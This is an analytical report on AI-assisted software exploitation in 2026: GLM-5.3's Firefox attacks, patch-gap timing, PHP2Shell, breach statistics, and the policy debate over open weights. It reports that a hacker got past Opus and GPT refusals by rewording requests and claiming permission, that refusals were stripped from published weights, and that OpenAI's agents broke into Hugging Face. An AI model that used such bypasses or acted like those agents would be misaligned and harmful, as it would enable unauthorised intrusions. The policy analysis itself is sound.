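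A flaw from the patch gap wasn't enough by itself. In one attempt the model managed to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's protections still kept it from the file, so it had to add several more stages. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The model rediscovered that flaw every time, as *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

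The six successes are less independent than they appear, because they relied on a shared flaw and three of the six releases were small updates to the release before. Epoch AI's results don't show how often GLM-5.3 would succeed now that the shared flaw is gone. But repeatedly finding an unpublished flaw is a more worrying skill than finding one by reading a patch, because better handling of patches would not prevent it.

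The $1,000 is the computing cost of one successful attack after the setup was complete. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. If an attacker had to pay for all of that and spread it over six attacks, each would cost about $17,000. A real attacker could probably skip some of the work, since they wouldn't need to hide later information from the model. Ament and colleagues say they meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. That is a fair description of the tools and the single instruction, but a less accurate one of the team that spent $100,000 getting the experiment to work.

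They presented the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.AI's, stopped them. So abliteration would have added nothing here, and running the model privately would only have hidden the work from hosts that didn't intervene.

The same approach failed against Chrome and cost about another $100,000. Kumari reports that Anthropic had used GLM-5.3-Flash to produce a Chrome exploit for $20.40, but a researcher had supplied the flaws. Ament and colleagues don't take their failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. It is at least evidence that good defences can still stop this model from exploiting a widely used browser at this price.

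### From visible fix to installed update

Anthropic had studied the patch gap in June with its own closed models, using 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). The median time between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and its release to users was 19 days.

Each model received the patch, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix. Mythos Preview turned 14 of the 18 patches into a crash and eight into an exploit that ran its own code. The first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits and Opus 4.6 produced one, with safeguards switched off.

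This task was easier than Epoch AI's because the researchers told the models which code change mattered and ran the engine by itself, without the browser's other defences. The results still suggest that open models improved a lot over the summer. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, so an open model from June would probably have turned very few of these patches into exploits.

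Xiao and colleagues also tested 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, so a model has to compare compiled programs. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each. No other model built one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploitable, and Mythos Preview could crash the system with 13 of those. Epoch AI hasn't tried this with open models.

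| Event | Time after the fix becomes visible |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's first exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | Under 1 hour |
| GLM-5.3's complete attacks on Firefox | 12–48 hours, if the attacker starts at once |
| Next browser release, on a weekly schedule | Up to 7 days |
| Windows Autopatch (Microsoft's update service for companies) has offered the update to 90% of devices | 7 days |
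| Windows Autopatch forces a restart | 11 days |
| Median Firefox release in Anthropic's study | 19 days |

The Windows and Firefox delays have different causes. Microsoft normally publishes a fix and the update together, so the danger comes from companies that are slow to install the update. Mozilla's fix is public before users have an update to install.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose that a fix becomes public at a random point in the week and goes out with the next release, and that an attacker who starts immediately needs *e* days to build an exploit. The average time during which the attacker has an exploit and users have no update is then

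(7 − *e*)² / 14

days. If the exploit takes two days, that is 1.8 days, and if it takes half a day, 3.0 days. Under the old 19-day median, an attacker who needed two days had 17 left. Weekly releases help a great deal, then, although faster attackers win some of the time back. The real exposure is longer if a fix sits in a test version first, and it lasts until the user restarts the browser. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them.

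Attackers already move at this speed. GitLab, a platform where companies store and build software, patched a flaw of the highest severity on 10 September. SC Media's *Max severity GitLab path traversal flaw under active reconnaissance* reports that by 6:00 UTC the next morning, the security company watchTowr had seen probes for the flaw on its decoy servers.

An exploit is still only part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues point out that the attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. In the Firefox case, the attacker has to get people to visit the page.

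### The October flaws

Two flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, caused the most alarm. PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known. An attacker without an account could use the flaws to run code on a web server, and PHP's developers rated both 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* credits the discovery to Ryan Austin of the firm Calif, who used GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's vetted Daybreak programme. Sundararajan's *Black October* explains that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, also found the flaws using in-house models. The maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years without realising how serious it was. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* notes that the PHP Foundation has one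 full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

Details of the flaws leaked before the fixes came out on 21 October. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to use the flaws as early as 17 October. The US National Security Agency told website owners to patch immediately or go offline until they could, and several governments took sites down. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, then counted millions of attempts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*.

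Most of those attempts seem to have failed. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* follows up on the main disclosures of 16–23 October.

| Flaw | Fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | 24 firewalls taken over, many attempts elsewhere |
| GitLab, severity 10 | 21 October | None reported |
| GitLab, an earlier related flaw | 12 October | Attempts, including on the Alpine Linux project, which found no sign of success |
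| Brotli, a decoder used in Node.js and other software | 21 October | On the US government's list of exploited flaws, but few public details |
| Plex, software for home media servers | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and proxy software |
| eMudhra, an issuer of website certificates | Chrome blocked the weak keys on 17 October | None confirmed |

The firewalls, made by Palo Alto Networks, were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream Research, which reported the campaign, found signs that the attacker had used AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Nobody has publicly linked an open-weight model to the campaign or to the attempts on GitLab. Hacktron attributes most of the recent high-profile exploits by researchers, including those for GitLab, to people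 with access to frontier models.

Much of the exposure came from users and organisations neglecting to update their software. Plex users had already had more than two months to update when the attacks began, about a day after a researcher published an account of the flaws. A week after the PHP disclosure, the number of vulnerable machines that Wiz could see online had fallen by about 67%, but nearly half the affected organisations still had at least one. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions without active support.

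PHP2Shell also makes it hard to attribute the risk to only open or only closed models. A closed model found the flaws and helped a careful researcher get them fixed, but attackers then learned where to look from the fix and the publicity around it. The Center for AI Safety reports that Microsoft's largest-ever update, released around the same time, fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude's help. Attackers with a capable open model can study each such fix to look for a way into systems that haven't installed it.

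### Could an open model have used PHP2Shell?

Hacktron tested five models by giving them a working PHP2Shell exploit written for one server and asking them to adapt it to a second, isolated server with a realistic set-up. Real attacks require this adaptation because the exploit depends on the details of each target.

| Model | Outcome | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (closed) | Succeeded | 3 hours 28 minutes | $100 |
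| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Succeeded | 6 hours 10 minutes | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | Ran code on a local copy, but not on the target | Over 20 hours | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Never completed the first step | Over 18 hours | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | Never completed the first step | Over 20 hours | $4 |

Hacktron suggests that this gap helps explain why mass exploitation didn't follow. If the attack requires a frontier model and criminals mostly have open ones, few of them can carry it out. Hacktron also suggests a simpler explanation, that stolen data is hard to turn into money and crime can lead to prison.

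The gap on this task fits Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, but the test covered only one target, with one result per model and very uneven budgets. GLM-5.3 used $26 of computing, compared with about $1,000 for each of Epoch AI's Firefox attacks, so it might have succeeded with more attempts. Moonshot had filtered cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may have contributed to that model's failure, but the filtering would not have affected DeepSeek's model, which failed at the same point. Hacktron, a security company that does its own research with frontier models, found open models good at common web flaws, which are what many criminals look for.

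A skilled outsider could also carry out the exploit. Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* reports that somebody broke into a PHP server after about 19 hours and claimed about $2,000 in Bitcoin. The owner had left the server unpatched as a public challenge.

### Break-ins through November

At the end of November, Reuters published a survey of 16 security, technology and insurance companies about October. Most had seen large increases in breaches, many of them between 30% and 100% compared with October 2025 or the rest of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Cisco's caseload was more than double its average for the year. Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps hacked firms recover, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had in the first half of the year.

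Other firms in the survey saw less change. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) reports that Rapid7's total rose 41% while its critical incidents stayed level. Sophos and Huntress had about as many cases as a year earlier, though Sophos billed 23% more hours.

The firms counted different things, including breaches, customer calls and critical cases. A victim turned away by one firm may call several others and be counted more than once, and alarming news prompts more calls. Still, so many separate increases are hard to dismiss, and the rise in October was probably real.

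It is harder to say how much of the increase came from AI. The experts Reuters spoke to blamed "freely available agentic tools". The phrase describes software that lets a model work through a long task, and it doesn't necessarily refer to open-weight models, because such software can also run closed ones. The Center for AI Safety describes two large automated campaigns that came to light in October, one against more than 100 companies and one against hundreds of organisations through a tool called ARTEX, but it doesn't name the models used.

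The month's largest loss was the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. The Business Times mentions it alongside breaches that people attribute to AI, but hackers were stealing large sums from cryptocurrency exchanges long before these models existed.

### The argument over which is worse

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, made the case against open models in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June. He argued that attackers who used a closed model had always risked exposing their methods and targets in the developer's logs, and he believed this had held many of them back. Now they could run a nearly equal model on eight high-end graphics chips in a warehouse. He predicted that an underground market in such services would emerge and that attackers would, probably within the year, automate their work as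 programmers had with Claude Code. He proposed spreading the best models widely among defenders, even if some attackers got access too.

The automated campaigns of October fit his forecast, but it isn't clear that private models caused them. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) also describes a case that counts against his view of logging. A hacker with little skill used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, in more than 1,000 sessions. The models flagged ten requests in total, and he got past each objection by rewording the request and insisting that he had permission. Investigators learned his name because he had edited his CV on a server he was using for attacks. The logs plainly hadn't deterred him, though they may well deter a careful spy.

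Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter that Lawfare publishes, instead concluded from this case that he expects strict guardrails to achieve little, because a model can't tell an authorised tester from a criminal without knowing the user's intent. He thinks open models will soon make the question of guardrails irrelevant anyway, and that governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He believes the hacker could have done the same with Qwen 3.6, which runs locally, though he cites no test of that.

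He is probably right about routine break-ins, but "moot" goes too far for harder targets. In Hacktron's October test, getting a working exploit still depended on access to a closed model. Because a vetted researcher found PHP2Shell, the maintainers could start on a fix before the flaws became public. The leak shortened that head start, but if criminals had found the flaws first, the maintainers might have had no warning.

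Henry Papadatos of SaferAI doesn't think the most capable models are the riskiest. Epoch AI's experiment is good evidence for his view, because GLM-5.3 helped throughout with an attack that Anthropic's public models are supposed to refuse. Papadatos expects attackers to gradually move to open models as the safeguards on closed ones improve. The hacker in Uren's case had no reason to switch, because he had so little trouble with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The record up to December doesn't show whether others have switched, partly because attacks with private models are hard to identify.

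A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected incidents to accelerate, but did not expect a sudden jump in risk. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had changed in the more than a month since its release. He was answering people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

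On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous. He now thought "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the industry has to change how it maintains software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe.

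The Reuters figures are closer to the acceleration Lambert described than to a collapse of public infrastructure. Critical incidents didn't rise at every firm, and owners chose to take down most of the websites that went offline over PHP. But October is a poor test of his claim about open models, because nobody knows how many of the attackers used one.

His comparison with GLM-5.3 has a bigger weakness. By the time its weights came out in August, the participants in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for about four months. If Mythos had been released openly in April, criminals could have used it against software that nobody had yet checked with a model that strong. A quiet September therefore shows at most that releasing such a model was tolerable after defenders had a head start, whereas Lambert's claim was about a release without one.

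## Limits on release, hosting and access

When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. During that time GLM-5.3 was effectively a closed model, available to subscribers through Z.AI's own service and to selected security partners in controlled environments. Axios reports that Z.AI admitted it couldn't control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

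Most limits on AI models need someone between the user and the model, which is a weakness once anyone can download the weights. After that, a measure makes a difference only if it has changed something that publication can't undo, such as the abilities in the weights or the number of unpatched machines.

### What two weeks can achieve

Sources disagree about how long the delay lasted. The Italian IT firm noze, in *GLM-5.3*, says Z.AI released the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule. The German site KIberblick, in an article also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives 28 August and says Z.AI missed its announced date.

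Any refusal training that Z.AI added in those days didn't hold for long, since developers published altered versions within days of the release.

Fixing flaws is more useful than limiting access to models, because a patched flaw stays fixed no matter who has the model. Axios reports Z.AI's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws by the day of the announcement, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

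But flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, and two weeks is very little time to do that. In the week after the PHP2Shell disclosure, when governments were telling people to patch at once, the number of vulnerable machines online fell by about 67%. If it had fallen by the same proportion in the second week, about 11% would have remained. Users also can't start patching until a fix is available. Maintainers must first check the report, write the fix and release it, and many have hardly any staff.

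*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.AI's temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models. A delay of several months, with many more defenders taking part, could achieve much more than Z.AI's two-week delay did. Z.AI's model card gives benchmark scores but no results from the partner testing, so it doesn't show what the delay achieved.

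### Licence terms

According to noze, the GLM-5.3 licence is almost the same as the standard MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software freely, but it adds one condition. A company that sells access to hosted models must pass a Z.AI security review before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over twelve months. Products with the model built in are exempt, as are services that only pass requests on to another host.

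The clause therefore applies to the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams and reputations to protect, but not to the start-up SC Media describes, which rents out altered versions of models including GLM-5.3. The licence explicitly allows fine-tuning and derivative works, and a criminal would ignore its terms.

The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence without such a clause. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model. Flash is also the model behind Anthropic's cheap Chrome exploit.

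Hardware requirements probably keep more people from running the full model than the licence does. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 GB, far more than an ordinary personal computer has. This barrier remains after release but falls as hardware gets cheaper and people compress the models further. Within about a week of the release, noze found several independently compressed versions.

### Testing before release

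Before deciding to publish the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make the model by retraining it. Governments could require every developer of a capable open model to run the same kind of test. If a developer decides not to publish, that decision holds only while the weights stay secure. Publication can't be reversed, so developers have to use the test to predict what people will do with the model later.

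GLM-5.2 shows how difficult that is. The further training that turned it into GLM-5.3 raised the number of ExploitGym tasks solved within the two-hour budget from 29 to 105, according to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*. With six hours the number rose from 39 to 130. (These aren't hours on a clock. As noze points out, Z.AI adjusted the budgets for how fast each model produces text.)

A test that ignores later training will therefore understate the risk from some models. AISI and CAISI showed with Kimi K3 that testing before release is practical even for a Chinese model, but they tested the hosted version, so they couldn't measure what retraining might add. Such tests can limit releases only if someone has the authority to block a release, and neither the British nor the American government has that authority over a company in Beijing.

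### Keeping the ability out of the weights

In biology, filtering dangerous material out of the training data has worked fairly well for small models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

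That was more than ten times as much resistance as existing methods achieved by changing a model after its main training. Those methods include tamper-resistant training, in which developers simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights to make it fail. This approach had looked promising in 2024, but Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to the attack could break the defences they tested. A defence that works only against the attacks its developers simulated isn't much use on published weights, because an attacker can keep trying other settings.

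Even the result in *Deep Ignorance* covers only a cheap attack. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the longest attack required about

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹

operations. A high-end chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about nine hours, at a cost of less than $20 at the $2 an hour that Anthropic's altered GLM-5.3 cost. An attacker would also have to collect the text, which may be the harder part. Still, this is a long way from the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

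Filtering training data is harder for cyber than for biology because the dangerous skill is mostly ordinary programming. A developer can remove papers on dangerous biological viruses without making a model worse at writing emails or fixing websites. But the ability to read unfamiliar code, notice that it mishandles memory and work out what happens next is useful for both repairing a program and attacking it. If the developer removes that ability, the model becomes worse at programming and defense.

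Hacking skill is also easier to restore after filtering. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a model can practise by itself and learn from its successes without the filtered text. In biology, the equivalent check may take weeks in a laboratory. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI improved GLM-5.3's hacking through this kind of practice, rewarding the model when it found flaws.

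Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the main 2026 attempt at this in cyber, doubled the model's failure rate in the company's test, from 9.5% to 19.0%. On tasks like those in the test, an attacker could probably make up much of the difference by paying for more attempts. If tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, the filtered model would succeed at least once in two tries 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the unfiltered model in one try. Real attempts are less independent than that, and filtering may matter more on difficult tasks that need specialised knowledge.

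A developer can also leave hacking practice out of post-training. This reduces general ability less than filtering does, since the model still learns to program. Leaving it out would have made GLM-5.3 weaker at exploitation, although another group with similar resources could have added the practice later.

### What a hosting platform can remove

Platforms that distribute a model can still take down copies after its developer has published it. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same publisher still offered other altered models there, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download only after accepting conditions. Other publishers were still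 marketing models for attacks. Hugging Face didn't respond when he asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

Hugging Face's policy seems to depend on a model's purpose, which is difficult to establish from its weights. Two publishers could upload identical files, one advertised as an attack tool and the other as an unrestricted assistant. If Hugging Face acts only on the advertising, publishers will describe their models more carefully and the files will remain available.

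Platforms can act quickly when the rule is clear, but even an undisputed takedown doesn't reach existing downloads or copies on other sites. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a researcher's scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November. The scan found five with malware that would infect the user's computer. Hugging Face disabled all five, but people had already downloaded them 2,428 times, and one copy was still available on Ollama.

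A stricter policy on altered models would make some unskilled users give up, because they would have to find a copy elsewhere or remove the refusals themselves. Removing refusals is easy for small models but more expensive for one as large as GLM-5.3. The policy would hardly affect a skilled attacker, who can download the official GLM-5.3 and describe an attack as a test. To stop that, Hugging Face would have to remove the official model too, which many defenders use.

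### Washington's measures

The US government has direct power over American closed models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). A day later, Jie Tang of Z.AI called the sudden restriction of frontier models "deeply regrettable" and presented the open-weight GLM-5.2 as the alternative.

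The suspension either had exceptions or ended fairly soon, since Hugging Face tried Fable 5 after the July attack on its systems. By October, Hacktron was using Mythos 5.1, a later version of the other model.

Limits on closed models can give defenders time, but how much depends heavily on who keeps access. CAISI estimated that both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were about four months behind the frontier in hacking. If a new closed model has a four-month lead and only vetted defenders can use it, they have four months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similarly capable model. If the government suspends everyone's access for the first month, defenders have only three left, because the developers of open models keep working during the suspension.

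A suspension could still be right if, for example, someone had found an easy way around a closed model's safeguards. It might also slow the progress of open models a little if their developers train on the outputs of closed ones, as American officials claim. But it isn't a substitute for the defensive work, and a long suspension could waste most of the lead that made the closed model worth restricting.

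Other American proposals also look weak against models that people have already downloaded. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that lawmakers responded to the Hugging Face breach with a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. A switch could help with OpenAI's agents, which ran on computers OpenAI controlled. But anyone running GLM-5.3 on their own machines could disable the switch or cut the connection it depends on.

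The Trump administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese developers over alleged theft of American technology, and some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Sanctions might make future models harder to build, but they wouldn't affect those already published. A ban would mainly stop law-abiding companies from using the models.

### The defenders' case for open models

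On 24 July, a group of technology companies published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), opposing "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter had 32 signatories according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), and 235 by 2 August according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed after the letter came out.

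The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that a developer loses control after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that closing a model doesn't in itself make it safe, since people can still breach or misuse it and it can fail in ways outsiders don't see. If a few companies control the best models, a failure at one affects everyone who depends on it.

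The letter's best evidence came from Hugging Face's response, only days earlier, to the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the company first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5. The model's guardrails could not identify the work as defensive. The company then switched to GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly".

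Vetted access to closed models helps approved defenders, who get fewer refusals, but a company under attack can't wait for an identity check, and many small organisations will never have applied. An open model also remains available when a closed provider has an outage, changes its rules or receives a government order, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can withdraw a published model, which is usually an argument against open weights but is also a good reason for defenders to have one ready for an incident.

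A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can also analyse stolen passwords and private records without sending them to another firm. Researchers can examine open weights directly, which is how Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. The same access lets others look for better safeguards.

But the model that helped Hugging Face was the official GLM-5.2, with its refusal training intact. The case supports publishing capable models with reasonable refusals. It is much weaker evidence on whether platforms should distribute altered copies, and it doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall. Defenders also have to find and patch every important flaw, while an attacker can use the same model to look for one they missed.

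Many signatories would benefit from wide use of open models. Nvidia sells chips to run them on and has since bought Hugging Face. According to AsiaOne, the heads of Microsoft and Palantir have argued that open models help control the cost of AI. OpenAI's position is less simple, because three weeks after the letter its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape" and linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3.

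### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that didn't sign. Three days after the letter, its chief executive replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. That threat doesn't depend on whether they publish the weights or whether American businesses use the models.

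He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. But according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, he disputes that they make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while preparing a defence would take years.

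That is a strong argument about biology, but it applies only partly to cyber. A software maker can sometimes write a fix within days and send it to millions of machines, which has no equivalent in vaccine production. Many owners don't install fixes for months, though, and hospital equipment or industrial controllers may never get them. A powerful open model could therefore help defenders of well-maintained software while making neglected systems easier to attack.

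Instead of a ban, Amodei wants the government to keep powerful chips from authoritarian countries, stop large-scale distillation and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. These measures apply before a model's weights are public, when governments have the most influence. It is too late for them to affect GLM-5.3, and the testing requirement would affect Chinese developers only if China adopted something similar or American platforms refused to host untested models.

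Critics saw the reply as a ban in effect. In the rest of the title of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Anthropic has released no open-weight models, so it would lose little from strict rules. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, adds that in June, when Washington pulled Fable 5, Anthropic had argued much the same case as the letter.

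Masnick's accusation goes too far if developers only have to run tests and publish the results, but it is more persuasive if a model must pass to be released. A closed model with dangerous abilities could pass because of its classifiers, monitoring and vetted access, but an open model with the same abilities would fail any realistic test because the testers would have to assume that someone will remove its refusals. Until developers can make safeguards that resist removal, applying the same rule to both kinds of model would in practice limit how capable open models may be. That may be justified for the most dangerous skills, but in cyber it would also limit how good open models could be at programming and deny defenders like Hugging Face the strongest models they could run themselves.
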